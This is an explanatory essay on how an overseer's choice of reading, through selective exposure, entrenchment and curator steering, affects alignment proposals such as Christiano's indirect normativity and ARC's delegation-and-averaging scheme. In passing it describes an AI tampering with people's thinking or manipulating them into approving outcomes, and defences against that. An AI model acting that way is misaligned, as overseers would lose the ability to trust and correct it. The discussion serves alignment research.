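# Letting an AI's Overseer Choose What to Read: Selective Exposure and Motivated Inquiry

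## Who decides what a reflecting overseer reads

Selective exposure is the habit of choosing what to read, watch or hear according to whether it agrees with a view one already holds. Social psychologists began studying it seriously after 1957, when Leon Festinger published a theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. It also matters for AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people want. Some alignment proposals would have an AI serve what a person or group, here called the overseer, approves of after long reflection. Somebody has to choose what the overseer reads while reflecting.

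An overseer's first reactions make a poor target for an AI. They often rest on a factual mistake, a passing mood or ignorance of the other side's case, and an AI rewarded for immediate approval will tend to produce whatever looks good at a glance. This is the appeal of a reflection procedure, which is a specified way, real or hypothetical, for the overseer to think a question through before giving a verdict.

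No human can read everything written on a contested question, though advanced AI may loosen that limit. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, foresees each person running billions of simulated reflections, each covering millions of years of thought. But those reflections would start from different points and proceed in different ways, so someone would still have to decide which of them counts. Even a reader with time for every argument would have to read them in some order.

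Suppose an overseer must decide whether some AI systems deserve moral protection, such as whether deleting or overworking them could wrong them. She leans towards "no". Forty arguments are available, twenty on each side, and she has time to read ten. There are about 848 million ways to pick ten from forty, so she needs a rule for choosing.

Some invented numbers make the choices comparable. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the systems deserve protection, which is odds of 3 to 7. Each argument for protection multiplies those odds by 1.5, and each argument against divides them by 1.5. She takes every argument at face value, without asking how it reached her. Nobody weighs moral arguments this neatly, but the numbers provide a benchmark. If she reads all forty arguments, they cancel out and she stays at 30 per cent.

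### Five things an overseer could control

Whoever chooses the questions already has some control over what the overseer reads. If the overseer is considering whether it is wrong to hurt these systems, asking "What do these systems lack that animals have?" will bring back true answers, but nearly all of them will favour "no". "What makes it wrong to hurt an animal, and do these systems have any of it?" covers much the same ground and can also bring back support for "yes". A narrow question can keep people from noticing a mistake even when they have no stake in the answer. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) describes a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. People learn that the triplet 2-4-6 fits a hidden rule, guess "successive even numbers", and test the guess by proposing more successive even numbers. If the real rule is only "numbers increasing in size", every triplet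 they propose fits it, so they never find out that their guess is wrong.

The wording of what people read also affects their judgement. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), gave 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy a choice between a safe and a risky rescue programme. When the options stated how many people would die, 79 per cent took the risk, compared with 32 per cent when equivalent options stated how many would be saved.

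When the overseer chooses a source, she accepts or excludes many arguments at once. Forethought observes that politicians pick advisers who broadly share their worldview, then ask them how to carry it out rather than whether it is wrong. The overseer could do the same in good faith by consulting only engineers who think of the systems as tools. Some sources may also be missing before she starts choosing. Forethought imagines digital minds designed never to complain, even in a servitude that might be bad. If the systems were like that, they would add nothing to the "yes" pile, and an overseer who took their silence as contentment would count it as evidence for "no".

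The choice of individual arguments can also change the overseer's estimate, even if every argument is sound. If she picks seven that agree with her and three that do not, her estimate that the systems deserve protection falls from 30 per cent to about 8. If someone else gives her eight arguments for protection and two against, it rises to about 83 instead.

The order of reading makes no difference in this arithmetic, but it can change people's judgments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also used versions of the trolley problem, in which a person can save five people from a runaway boxcar at the cost of one life. Some participants read first about diverting the boxcar with a switch and then about pushing a man into its path; others read the cases in reverse order. Among those who began with the switch, 24 per cent rated the two acts as morally equal, compared with 45 per cent of those who began with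 the push. Philosophers were about as susceptible to the order effect as other academics. Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and had to wait fifteen seconds before answering. They took roughly twice as long, but the order effect did not shrink.

This is a limited warning, because those participants typically spent only a minute or two on a case, while a reflection procedure might allow weeks or years. Order also had no clear effect on the philosophers' support for a general principle about such cases (59 per cent against 62), although an earlier study by the same pair had found one. For the overseer, the most likely problem is that her verdict on one case will carry over to the next. If she has just decided that octopuses deserve protection, she may judge an AI system by the same standard, while a reader who considered the AI system first might not.

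Finally, someone decides when to stop. Suppose the overseer draws arguments at random from the forty, so nobody selects them, but stops as soon as the arguments for "no" lead by two. This will happen within ten draws about 55 per cent of the time, and will leave her 84 per cent sure of "no". If she had committed to reading all ten, "no" would have led by two or more at the end only 36 per cent of the time. When "no" never leads by two, it finishes level or behind, and she may then feel that she needs to read an eleventh argument. Yudkowsky described this pattern in the essay *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation*, where people end a search when they like the current best answer and prolong it when they do not. Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019), in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, observed motivated stopping in the laboratory. Their participants sampled less evidence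 before reaching a desirable conclusion than before an undesirable one, even though accuracy was rewarded.

### Steering and entrenchment

A curator is any person or system, such as a search engine or an AI assistant, that selects, orders or words the material the overseer sees. Steering means moving the overseer's verdict by the choice of material, even when each item is true. The list of eight arguments for protection and two against is steering, because it moves her from 30 per cent to 83 per cent, while all forty arguments would have left her at 30.

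The obvious protection is self-directed inquiry, in which the overseer decides what to ask, what to read, in what order and when to stop. It exposes her to entrenchment, in which inquiry leaves her more confident in her prior verdict (the answer she leaned towards at the start) than the available arguments warrant. With her own seven-to-three selection, and no curator involved, she ends up 92 per cent sure of "no", although all forty arguments together support only 70 per cent. Forethought raises the possibility that people might want to act only on a similar, constrained kind of reflection that cannot depart from some preferred starting belief, such as a religious doctrine or an overriding concern for biological humans. One may think they are entitled to do so. But an entrenched person comes away believing that the arguments were on their side, unlike someone who keeps a commitment out of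 loyalty and admits that the arguments are evenly matched.

Assigning the overseer's reading, instead of letting her choose it, can prevent that, but whoever picks the material can still steer her. Suppose the rule requires five arguments from each side, and the arguments on each side vary in strength. A curator who wants a "yes" can pick five strong arguments for protection, each doubling the odds, and five weak ones against, each dividing the odds by only 1.2. The reading list looks fair, but the overseer ends up at 85 per cent.

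Steering and entrenchment can also occur together, for example when an assistant notices which way the overseer leans and gives her more material that leans the same way. Self-directed inquiry doesn't always remove the curator, either. When someone types her own questions into a search engine, the engine still sets the order of the answers. An arrangement can therefore give the overseer some of the five choices and leave the rest to someone or something else.

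### Names for the ways a reader goes wrong

Researchers use many overlapping labels for one-sided reading and thinking. *A New Method for Re-Analyzing Evaluation Bias* lists eight, including "myside bias" and "partisan bias". A few are enough here, as long as each keeps a distinct meaning.

Selective exposure is any choice of material that depends on whether it agrees with the chooser's views. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of the former US vice-president Dick Cheney, who reportedly required hotel televisions to be on a conservative news channel before he entered the room. Psychologists call a preference for agreeing material a congeniality bias, and measure it by how many more agreeing than disagreeing items people choose. Across the studies the paper pooled, the bias was moderate, at a little over a third of a standard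 deviation.

Confirmation bias is broader than selective exposure. Nickerson defines it as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour an existing belief or the hypothesis in hand, usually without noticing. It affects search when someone who suspects that a new neighbour is unfriendly asks around only about the times he was rude. A football supporter shows the same bias in judgement by finding a replay conclusive when it favours the home side and blurry when it does not. Wimmer, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the impact of narrativity on the congeniality bias*, treat the congeniality bias as the earliest stage of confirmation bias, in which people select information. Taking the choice of reading away from the overseer therefore removes her selective exposure but does not change her bias in judging what she reads.

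Motivated reasoning is reasoning shaped by the desire to reach a particular conclusion. Confirmation bias requires no such desire, as the people guessing at 2-4-6 showed. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) gives the example of a student who wants to believe she will succeed academically and so recalls more of her past successes than her failures. Kunda adds that people can believe what they want only if they can construct a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. Sometimes they can't, and they accept the unwelcome conclusion. This limit may only weakly constrain the overseer, because with twenty respectable arguments for "no" within reach, she will seldom lack material for a justification.

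Information avoidance is declining information that is free or easy to get because of what it might reveal. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) applies the term only when the person knows the information exists and would decline it even if it were free. Someone who knows their bank account is nearly empty and won't check the balance qualifies. An overseer would also qualify if she left a report on signs of distress in AI systems unopened because its findings might oblige her to act.

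### Three tests for the evidence

Whether overseers should choose their own reading is partly an empirical question, and an arrangement can do well on one measure but badly on another.

One test is whether the verdict depends less on the curator. Researchers can measure this by assigning similar readers to two curators with opposite aims and comparing their verdicts. In the running example, a curator who supplies eight arguments for protection and two against brings the overseer to 83 per cent, while one who supplies two for and eight against brings her to 4 per cent. If she chose for herself, that 79-point gap would close. But it would also close if she ignored both curators and entrenched herself at 8 per cent, so a smaller gap is not sufficient evidence on its own.

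Another test is whether readers with different prior verdicts move closer together. If a second overseer starts at 70 per cent, and each overseer picks seven agreeing arguments and three opposing ones, they finish at 8 and 92 per cent, and the gap between them grows from 40 points to 84. People can also move apart when they read the same things. Golman and colleagues recount a 1979 experiment in which Lord, Ross and Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it does not. Each side rated the study that contradicted its view as weaker, and the two sides ended further apart. Divergence does not prove bias, however. Golman and colleagues also note that readers who start from different beliefs can reasonably draw opposite lessons from the same report, because they have different grounds for trusting its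 source. Convergence can mislead too, since the curator with eight arguments for protection would steer both overseers, bringing them to 83 and 96 per cent, a gap of only 13 points. Forethought makes the same point about whole societies, whose values may converge on the wrong ones.

The remaining measure is accuracy, meaning whether readers who choose for themselves get more answers right where the truth is known. An experimenter can mark answers to questions of medicine or arithmetic, but there is no accepted set of correct answers about the moral protection of AI systems. If moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks, people dispute what they are, and Forethought suspects that the correct view would strike most of us as alien, so a view's strangeness would not count against it. If the right answer for the overseer is instead whatever she would approve of after ideal reflection,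 there is no independent answer to mark hers against, and people can disagree about which reflection counts as ideal.

Results from factual questions carry over to values only if the same reading habits work for both. That assumption is reasonable for contradictions, misread sources and factual errors, which undermine moral conclusions as much as any others. It is less safe for the weighing of moral considerations that remains once those errors are corrected. For example, researchers may be able to check the overseer's conclusion about whether a system's reports of distress match what goes on inside it, but they have no comparable way to check her view that such distress, if real, would make deleting the system wrong.

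## Proposals that put the overseer in charge of reflection

Nobody can check the overseer's moral verdict against a known correct answer, but a designer can still specify whose judgement an AI should follow and how that person should reach it. Several proposals leave most of that process to the overseer. They include careful defences against steering, but much less to prevent the overseer's existing views from becoming entrenched.

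### Deliberate first, score afterwards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "indirect normativity" to mean giving an AI a way to work out what to value, instead of writing the values down. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) proposed what was, to Christiano's knowledge, the first precise goal of this kind that would not obviously lead to a terrible outcome. He did not think it was an adequate way to control AI.

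The goal rests on a thought experiment in which a person, simulated from data about their brain, has unlimited computing power. They think for as long as they like, build whatever tools they want, and finally output a number, which the AI tries to make as high as possible. The AI doesn't have to run the simulation, which might take an impossible amount of computation. It only has to reason about what the simulated person would probably conclude, much as we can predict that they would give torture a low score.

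The simulated person therefore controls almost everything about the reflection. In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, an online discussion of the proposal, one critic imagined being locked in a box for life with a single moral question and answering it wrongly out of spite. Christiano replied that the person would probably begin by creating very pleasant surroundings and a community to work with, either copies of themselves or simulations of other people. Critics worried that early decisions about the surroundings could affect all the later ones, so small differences at the start might produce very different verdicts. They also worried that someone might create an attractive companion and put off the moral question forever. And they doubted that one person could keep a whole simulated community productive and its values stable.

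The overseer's choice of company also affects selective exposure. If she surrounds herself with copies of herself, she will hear few arguments she would not have thought of, and the copies will share any leaning she has towards "no".

*Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, another response to the proposal, objected that it leaves all the hard work to the simulated people, who must figure out how to extrapolate anyone's values. Christiano intended this, because he thought people facing a possible catastrophe should concentrate on surviving it and leave the philosophy to someone with more time. But a design that doesn't specify how people should reflect doesn't specify what they read either.

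Christiano later replaced the simulated person with real people. The AI keeps them safe and gathers resources while they deliberate however they want, then acts on their conclusions. Real people are harder to isolate from the AI than a simulation is, since they depend on it for protection and supplies. If its goal were simply to satisfy whatever they concluded, it would have a reason to tamper with their thinking. Christiano therefore proposed that people also rate short periods, such as an hour, giving lower ratings the more of their value they lost by changing as they did during that time. The AI's score is the final verdict multiplied by all of these ratings. If the AI killed someone and put a robot accomplice in their place, the rating for that hour would be about zero, and nothing later could make up for it.

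Multiplication makes the AI very sensitive to harms that people notice. Ten years contain about 87,700 hours, and a loss of one part in 100,000 every hour would cut the total to 42 per cent. But someone who spends those hours reading arguments that suit her views may notice no loss. She might also count becoming less sure of a cherished belief as a loss, and then the AI would score better by keeping opposing arguments away from her. Christiano offered the formula as a starting point and expected to find many problems with it.

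### A chain of delegates

A fuller version appears in Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded. Most of the report concerns a different problem, how to train an AI to answer plain factual questions honestly. For example, an AI guarding a diamond should say whether the diamond is still there, even if a thief has tampered with the camera so that it shows the diamond safely on its pedestal. An appendix then discusses how such answers could guide a powerful AI when people today lack the concepts to judge the far future. ARC's example of a question that may be beyond us is whether an alien form of life is morally valuable, which is similar to the overseer's question about AI systems.

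The AI first considers many actions, each leading to a different possible world. Most of these worlds contain people the overseer could hand her judgement over to, such as herself tomorrow if the AI locks the door tonight, and herself tomorrow if it doesn't. She asks the AI what happens to each of them and picks the one whose decisions she would trust most. ARC wants this choice to be local. If one version of her has eaten and the other has missed a meal, she will probably choose the one who has eaten, without trying to work out the long-run consequences.

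Her delegate then picks another delegate from the same set of possible worlds. The first delegate exists only in a predicted future, so the AI has to predict what she would say. The second delegate picks a third, and so on. After many rounds, the AI chooses the action it expects the final delegate to like best. By default, each delegate is the previous one's self from the next day, because people tend to trust someone so similar to them, but a delegate can instead name a wiser person or even a machine. She can also take advice, for example by having two AI systems debate which candidate to choose. Each person in the chain judges only the near future, but the last one may understand things that the first could not have put into words.

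ARC says this scheme depends on several conditions. It must be fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy while the AI carries out complicated plans to gain influence on their behalf. People must be content for AI systems to do only the basics while humans figure out what is good. The AI must be able to reason about what people want and would say at least as well as ARC does in describing the scheme, and the people must be "basically reasonable" to the same standard. Until people know what they want, the AI mainly has to protect them and collect resources they can use later. It doesn't have to predict the final delegate's opinions in detail.

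The condition about reasonable people offers little protection against one-sided reading. Hart and colleagues measured congeniality bias as an average across ordinary participants, most of whom would count as basically reasonable.

ARC accepts that if each person makes a small error in choosing the next, the process may go badly wrong. It replies that ordinary life carries the same risk. What people do today affects who they will be tomorrow, so anyone who hopes to reach good conclusions eventually is relying on the same "bucket brigade", with each day's self passing the task to the next. A cautious person could learn and change as gradually with the AI's help as without it. ARC claims only that the question is basically the same with or without AI, not that the chain leads somewhere good.

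This reply works better for random mistakes than for a steady preference. Suppose the overseer, who starts at 30 per cent, can choose every evening between two versions of tomorrow that differ only in whether she reads an argument for protection or one against it. In ordinary life, a slight taste for agreement might lead her to read six arguments against and four in favour over ten days, which would bring her down to 16 per cent. If she always delegates to her favourite version of tomorrow, the same slight taste leads her to read ten arguments against and none in favour, and she ends up below 1 per cent. In ordinary life, people also hear arguments they did not choose, from colleagues, relatives and strangers. ARC mentions a possible safeguard, which is to delegate to a spread of possible people when one's favourite is unusually likely to choose badly, but the overseer would first have to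 suspect that her favourite was a bad choice.

### Averaging over possible futures

Honest answers to factual questions will reveal a stolen diamond or a missed meal, but they may not reveal that a conversation has subtly changed what someone will value in five years, because the person and any observers might not understand how it happened. ARC thinks its methods probably can't make an AI report this kind of influence, and looks for a defence that doesn't depend on recognising it.

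The example is a ten-second advertisement, chosen by a brilliant marketer whose only aim is to increase the number of paperclips. Five years after watching it, the viewer concludes that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their time to making them. Nothing in those five years looks wrong. If the AI judges outcomes by what the viewer eventually concludes, it has no reason to warn them about the advertisement.

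Before watching, though, the viewer could have seen many different advertisements and had no strong preference among them. The AI can consider the future self who would have watched each one. Almost all of these selves think that a world devoted to paperclips would be pretty bad, and the only one who disagrees is the one who saw the marketer's choice. ARC therefore proposes to judge the outcome by averaging over possible futures that look equally good to the person now. Nobody needs to detect the manipulation or understand how it worked. The method assumes that subtle manipulation is rare, in that it happens only when someone selects their actions very carefully.

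The AI itself might manipulate people, since it may be easier to make them pleased with the results than to get good results. To address this, ARC proposes having people in one possible future evaluate a different one. Making the people in a future easy to please would then not raise that future's score.

Christiano and colleagues describe averaging as their best current guess and acknowledge serious gaps. To defend against an outside attacker, the AI must work out what else the attacker could have done, which it may not be able to do. Averaging can also give the wrong result when good thinking depends on unusual conditions. Suppose people slowly lose their minds in any mixture of gases that isn't close to normal air. An AI that averaged over many possible atmospheres would conclude that losing one's mind was the proper outcome of deliberation. ARC would therefore have the AI use the average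 by default, but let it set the average aside in favour of the conditions closest to those humans are adapted to.

### Averaging when the reader prefers agreement

The marketer is an outsider trying to change someone's mind, but ARC's rule can also be applied to an overseer who misleads herself. The analysis below is an inference from the rule, not a result ARC reports, and it uses the running example's invented numbers.

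Averaging works well against a curator. If the overseer has no preference among the possible lists of ten arguments, the AI can average her final estimate over all of them. The result is 34 per cent, slightly above her starting point because an estimate that starts low has more room to rise than to fall. Only about 3 lists in 100 contain eight or more arguments for protection, so the curator's list of eight and two stands out as unusual.

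Suppose that she likes agreeable reading, and that the only lists that look good to her contain at least seven arguments against protection. The AI averages over those lists and gets 7 per cent. Averaging removes the influence of any particular list but keeps the bias they all share. A version of her who read five arguments from each side and stayed at 30 per cent would now be the outlier.

It would not be enough for the overseer to become indifferent to what her future selves read. Even if she judged tomorrow's possible selves only by whether they were fed, rested and safe, each would still choose her own reading. If nearly all of them made her usual seven-to-three selection, the average would be about 8 per cent. Averaging reveals influences that affect only a few of these selves, but not a habit that they all share.

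One repair would be to average over every possible reading list, including those the overseer dislikes. That brings back the 34 per cent, but somebody has to decide which arguments go into the pool. If the AI puts in thirty-two arguments for protection and eight against, a typical list of ten will contain eight for and two against, as the curator wanted. A different repair would extend ARC's point about the atmosphere. People have usually done their thinking among others who disagreed with them, so perhaps the AI should preserve contact with unwelcome arguments as well as normal air. To do this, though, the AI would sometimes have to overrule the overseer's choices and assign some of her reading.

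Christiano has considered a more restrictive defence against manipulation, in which people list in advance the influences they want and admit only those. Such a list would keep out the paperclip marketer, but it would also give an overseer who dislikes hearing opposing views an official way to exclude them.

### Gloor's thinking environment

Lukas Gloor's *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* describes self-directed inquiry in more detail. It divides a reflection procedure into an environment, which supplies the options, and a strategy, which is how the person uses them. Gloor's "favorite thinking environment" is a comfortable place to work, such as a mansion by a lake, with a superintelligent AI adviser that knows the various schools of philosophy and tries not to favour any values.

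The adviser answers questions and helps set up experiments in virtual reality. The person can talk to simulated historical figures or living philosophers, and study how other people's reflection turns out. They can test themselves for bias by simulating life as someone of another gender, ethnicity or social class. Copies of the person can live through an experiment and write up what they learned. Eventually the person, or a copy they trust, gives the AI a precise statement of their values. The person decides what to ask, which experiments to run and when to stop, so the adviser mainly controls how its answers are worded.

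Some of these experiments could expose a problem with self-directed inquiry. A person could find out what they would have come to value if they had read the philosophers Derek Parfit and Peter Singer after a particular blog instead of before it. The overseer could test her forty arguments in the same way, by giving copies of herself different reading lists in different orders and comparing their verdicts. She would then know how much her own verdict depended on her choices, which no human reader can find out today. But she would have to want to run the experiment, and the comparison would not show which copy was right.

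Gloor places strategies for moral reflection on a spectrum from conservative to open-minded. Someone with a conservative strategy protects convictions they already hold, and at the extreme has nothing left to learn from reflection. An open-minded person tries to learn as much as possible before forming convictions and gives no view special treatment. Gloor thinks either extreme is unwise for most people. Even an open-minded person has to become more conservative towards the end, or the inquiry will never produce an answer.

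He also gives two reasons why a conservative strategy can be respectable. Designing a reflection procedure already requires many judgement calls, and someone qualified to make them may be qualified to settle some moral questions straight away. People may also have more reliable intuitions about familiar moral problems than about the right sequence of virtual-reality experiments. But Gloor says that open-mindedness is clearly right for someone who doesn't fully understand the options, and that intelligent and otherwise decent people have often failed to notice moral catastrophes around them. The overseer's question about AI systems is new, and she has time to read only a quarter of the arguments, so on Gloor's account she has good reason to stay open-minded.

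However, the overseer has to start with some values. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a similar difficulty for AI agents that are supposed to learn their values while they act. An agent without any values would have no motivation to do anything, including learn. But most values give an agent a reason to prevent further changes to them, and an agent that learns while acting has many chances to influence which values it adopts next. An overseer who picks her own reading has the same chances. To choose a book, she needs some view of what matters, and that view will affect which books seem worth her time.

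Gloor lists many ways for reflection to go wrong even in these luxurious conditions. The order in which people encounter ideas might affect their conclusions, perhaps because they grow more attached to their principles each time they fit everything they know together. They might spend centuries in pleasure simulations and forget that they came to reflect. Some arguments might be unfairly persuasive, meaning that they exploit quirks of the human mind instead of revealing what people want. Gloor imagines a sweet so delicious that people would give up all their other values to eat more of it, and would feel as if they had been won over to a morality of sweets. A person who asks the adviser for whatever arguments most people find convincing could be given arguments that exploit similar quirks.

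The adviser is also a risk. Nobody can do philosophy without some method, so even an adviser that tries to be neutral brings its own commitments. It must also choose among several ways to phrase any answer, so the person would still have a curator. If the adviser wrongly believes that it knows the person's values better than they do, its advice could lead them astray. Gloor credits part of this worry to Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has debated these proposals with Christiano for years.

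Wei Dai has also doubted that people would think in the same way once they were comfortable and alone. People compete in discussion, arguing partly to show that they are clever, loyal or rich. Gloor suggests that without this competition, they might reflect more carefully, or their values might drift towards extremes that could never motivate them in everyday life. When people choose what to read, competition rewards them for sticking with their own side, but it also supplies opponents who will point out what they have missed. Christiano concedes that social influence makes his approach harder, because people may struggle to tell the influences they want from manipulation by others who have AI advisers.

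Wei Dai and Christiano disagreed more deeply about how anyone could tell that a procedure had worked. Wei Dai expected any particular scheme for imitating human deliberation to give different results from a group of people thinking in ideal conditions, and saw no way to gather enough evidence to show otherwise in the time available. Christiano answered that an AI does not need to reproduce anyone's ideal conclusions, but has to be competent and help people stay in control while they reflect in whatever way they prefer. This makes the AI's task easier, but it also means that the AI is not responsible for preventing entrenchment, since an overseer who prefers to read her own side is reflecting in the way she prefers.

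### Whether entrenchment is always a mistake

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher whom Gloor quotes at length, doubts that any reflection procedure has special authority. He examines the view that something is valuable for a person if an idealised version of that person would value it. Anyone who holds this view must explain which changes to a person count as improvements, because brainwashing and blows to the head also produce new versions of a person with new values.

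One answer Carlsmith considers is to give the person all the relevant information, but a being who could hold that much might be unrecognisable. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines and cannot explain why this would be better than happy puppies. Knowing all the facts would also not settle conflicts between this being's values, and its conclusions might depend on the order in which it learned them.

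Another answer is to use whichever procedure the person already favours. But people are often torn about that too, and the rule would mean they could never favour the wrong one. The last option is to use the procedure the person would favour after idealisation. This is circular, and a bad procedure could lead the person to endorse it. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might well approve of the brainwashing afterwards.

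An entrenched overseer can approve of her own procedure just as easily. After reading seven arguments against protection and three in favour, she is confident that the seven were on the right side, so she will probably think the reading list was sensible. Her approval at that stage is poor evidence that she read well.

Carlsmith concludes that people cannot leave everything to the selves they might become. He writes that "you must actively create yourself, often in the here and now". He gives the example of a novel that regularly turns people into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist knows that it would convert her. After reading it, she would see it as a window onto a better way of living, but now it looks to her like brainwashing. Leaving it unread would mean avoiding information, but it would also protect something she cares about.

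If Carlsmith is right, it can be reasonable to refuse some reading because of where it leads, so selective exposure is not always a mistake. Entrenchment is harder to defend because it also involves misjudging how strong the arguments are. An overseer who reads mostly her own side and then says the evidence shows the systems feel no distress has misjudged the evidence, and she cannot correct that error by choosing what kind of person to become. But if there is no privileged way to weigh moral considerations, there may be no exact level of confidence that the moral arguments warrant, and so no exact point at which entrenchment begins.

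Gloor sees no problem with a person whose values remain partly unsettled, so long as they understand their situation. He does see a problem if they would change their approach to reflection after learning what they had been taking for granted. This suggests telling the overseer how many arguments she has read from each side and how she came to pick them. If she then wants to read more, her confidence was a mistake by her own standards. It would be better to ask her what mixture of reading she would trust before she begins, because by the end she is likely to approve of whatever she did.

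### A survey on deferring to reflection

These designs also assume that people would accept the results of reflection, even results they dislike. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe tested a similar assumption in a project for the 2022 AI Safety Camp, a research programme. They surveyed about 1,000 US workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The sample was not nationally representative, and the questions did not mention AI.

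Participants gave their views on eight moral questions, from abortion to eating meat. They then considered seven mechanisms for reaching social policy: democracy, world-class experts, maximising happiness, maximising consent, friends and family, thinking for a long time, and debate between well-intentioned experts who disagree. For each mechanism, they said how far they agreed that a good social policy is one that comes from it. They answered first for an unspecified situation, then for a future society of very intelligent, educated and well-meaning people. In the third situation, the mechanism in that future society reached the opposite of the participant's own moral view, and in the fourth it did so on abortion in particular.

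More than 80 per cent of respondents thought it unlikely they would change their mind about a moral belief in the next ten years. Most of those who did not consider early abortion immoral said they would keep that view even if strong scientific evidence showed that the fetus was conscious. Yet when the mechanisms reached a verdict on abortion opposite to the respondents' own, the average response was still favourable for every mechanism except friends and family.

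Hobbhahn and Landgrebe treat this as mild evidence, partly because people tend to agree with whatever a survey states. On average, participants also expected every mechanism to produce a result closer to their own view. Those who expected this more strongly tended to approve of the mechanism more, although the correlations were all below 0.5. Accepting an unwelcome verdict is easy in a questionnaire, and these answers may not predict what people would do if a real procedure went against them.

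The results are less informative about self-directed inquiry, because the survey described a future society whose members are cleverer than anyone alive today and consider all perspectives before making a decision. Participants who said they would accept that society's verdict were accepting the judgement of people who had already heard the other side. Nobody asked them whether they would defer to people who had chosen their own reading.

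## What formal models say about choosing one's own evidence

In formal models from economics and philosophy, a perfectly rational overseer can choose all her own reading without becoming entrenched, as long as she remembers how she chose it. In some of these models, a reader's best choice is even a source that shares her view. The models also show how badly a reader can go wrong when she forgets where her evidence came from or misreads it.

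Most of this work relies on Bayesian updating, the rule behind the overseer's changing odds in the running example. The reader estimates how many times more likely a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false, and multiplies her odds by that ratio. Suppose an AI system is three times as likely to report distress if it feels distress as if it doesn't. A reader who starts at odds of 3 to 7 that the system feels distress moves to 9 to 7 after seeing such a report, or from 30 per cent to about 56 per cent.

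These models require a question with a true answer, such as whether the AI systems feel distress. The overseer can again start out 70 per cent sure that the answer is "no".

### Free evidence and better decisions

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that an ideal reasoner never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before she decides. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the problem to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, among others. Ayer imagined betting on a horse when one probability of a win takes account only of its champion jockey and another takes account of everything known about the race. He asked why we should prefer the second if each correctly reflects its own evidence. Good answered that someone who uses more evidence can expect to choose better. Frank Ramsey had reached a similar result in an unpublished note, and so had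 the Warsaw logician Janina Hosiasson in 1931.

The proof is short. Suppose the overseer must either permit or forbid the deletion of the systems, and can first run a free test. If she skips the test, she has to pick one action to cover every possible result. If she runs it, she can pick the best action for each result, and she remains free to pick the same one every time. In symbols, let f(j,k) be the probability of result k multiplied by the average payoff of action j when k occurs. Then

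Σₖ maxⱼ f(j,k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j,k)

The left side is the value of testing first, and the right side is the value of deciding now. The two values are equal if a single action is best whatever the result. Otherwise, testing first is strictly better.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, spell out what the proof assumes. Evidence is "free" only if getting it takes no money or time and means giving up no other opportunity. Looking must not change the facts her payoff depends on. The reasoner must maximise her expected payoff, update by Bayes's rule, and know in advance that she will. Even then, the benefit is only what she expects given her starting beliefs, and any particular piece of evidence may mislead her.

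If an overseer has time to read only ten of forty arguments, the theorem doesn't help her choose which ten, because it applies only to free evidence. It does make leaving a report on distress unopened harder to defend. If she can read the report without giving anything up, she cannot expect to decide better by leaving it unread unless another of the theorem's assumptions fails.

Ahmed and Salow think one of them can fail even for a careful reasoner. They imagine a clock with a single hand, sixty possible positions and no markings. An observer can tell where the hand points only to within one position on either side. If it points at 53, she learns that it points at 52, 53 or 54, and two of those numbers are even. Wherever the hand points, a glance makes the wrong answer to "odd or even?" look twice as likely as the right one. If someone offers her a 60-cent bet on each answer that pays a dollar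 if correct, she will refuse both before looking and buy the losing one afterwards.

The example works only if she can't tell exactly what she has learned. If she knew that her evidence was "52, 53 or 54", she could infer that the hand was at 53. Ahmed and Salow also consider the reply that she would put most of her confidence, perhaps 80 per cent, on the middle position, and that looking would then help. But readers often have only a blurred sense of how strong an argument was, so they may not always know what evidence they hold.

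### Why an ideal reasoner cannot plan to confirm her view

A related rule concerns beliefs rather than decisions. Take every belief the overseer might hold after reading something, weight each by how likely she thinks it is, and the average equals the belief she holds now. For a claim H and possible results e,

P(H) = Σ P(e) × P(H given e)

A Bayesian overseer cannot expect a report to leave her more confident on average, because if she did, she would already have reason to be more confident. This follows from the definition of conditional probability. The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* argues that a true Bayesian can therefore look for evidence to test a theory but never to confirm it.

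The rule assumes that she knows which results are possible and how likely each would be if H were true or false, and that she updates correctly on the result she gets. It also concerns only her own expectations. A friend who already knows that the systems feel distress can predict that honest evidence will tend to lower her confidence in "no".

In the earlier example, the overseer chose seven arguments for "no" and three against, and her confidence in "no" rose from 70 to 92 per cent. It rose because she treated arguments she had chosen as though they had arrived by chance. She knew before reading that seven would agree with her, because she had decided that herself, so the count gave her no new evidence. An ideal reasoner in her place would stay at 70 per cent if the arguments were as strong as expected, and would become less confident if the arguments for "no" were weaker than expected.

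In *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, Salow discusses a person who would like to believe that they are popular and might investigate in a way they expect to bring mostly good news. Salow argues that such intentionally biased inquiry is impossible, and that this supports a controversial principle about people's access to their own evidence. The unmarked clock is a challenge to the same sort of principle.

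In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst argues that people can rationally expect their opinions to drift when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that the right response to it is not obvious. In one of his examples, which the critical reply *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* examines, Haley has seven seconds to look at a word puzzle that has a solution if a fair coin landed heads and none if it landed tails. If she finds a word, she knows the coin landed heads, but if she finds nothing, she can't tell how strongly to suspect that she missed something obvious. Dorst argues that this imbalance can make a drift in her beliefs both predictable and rational.

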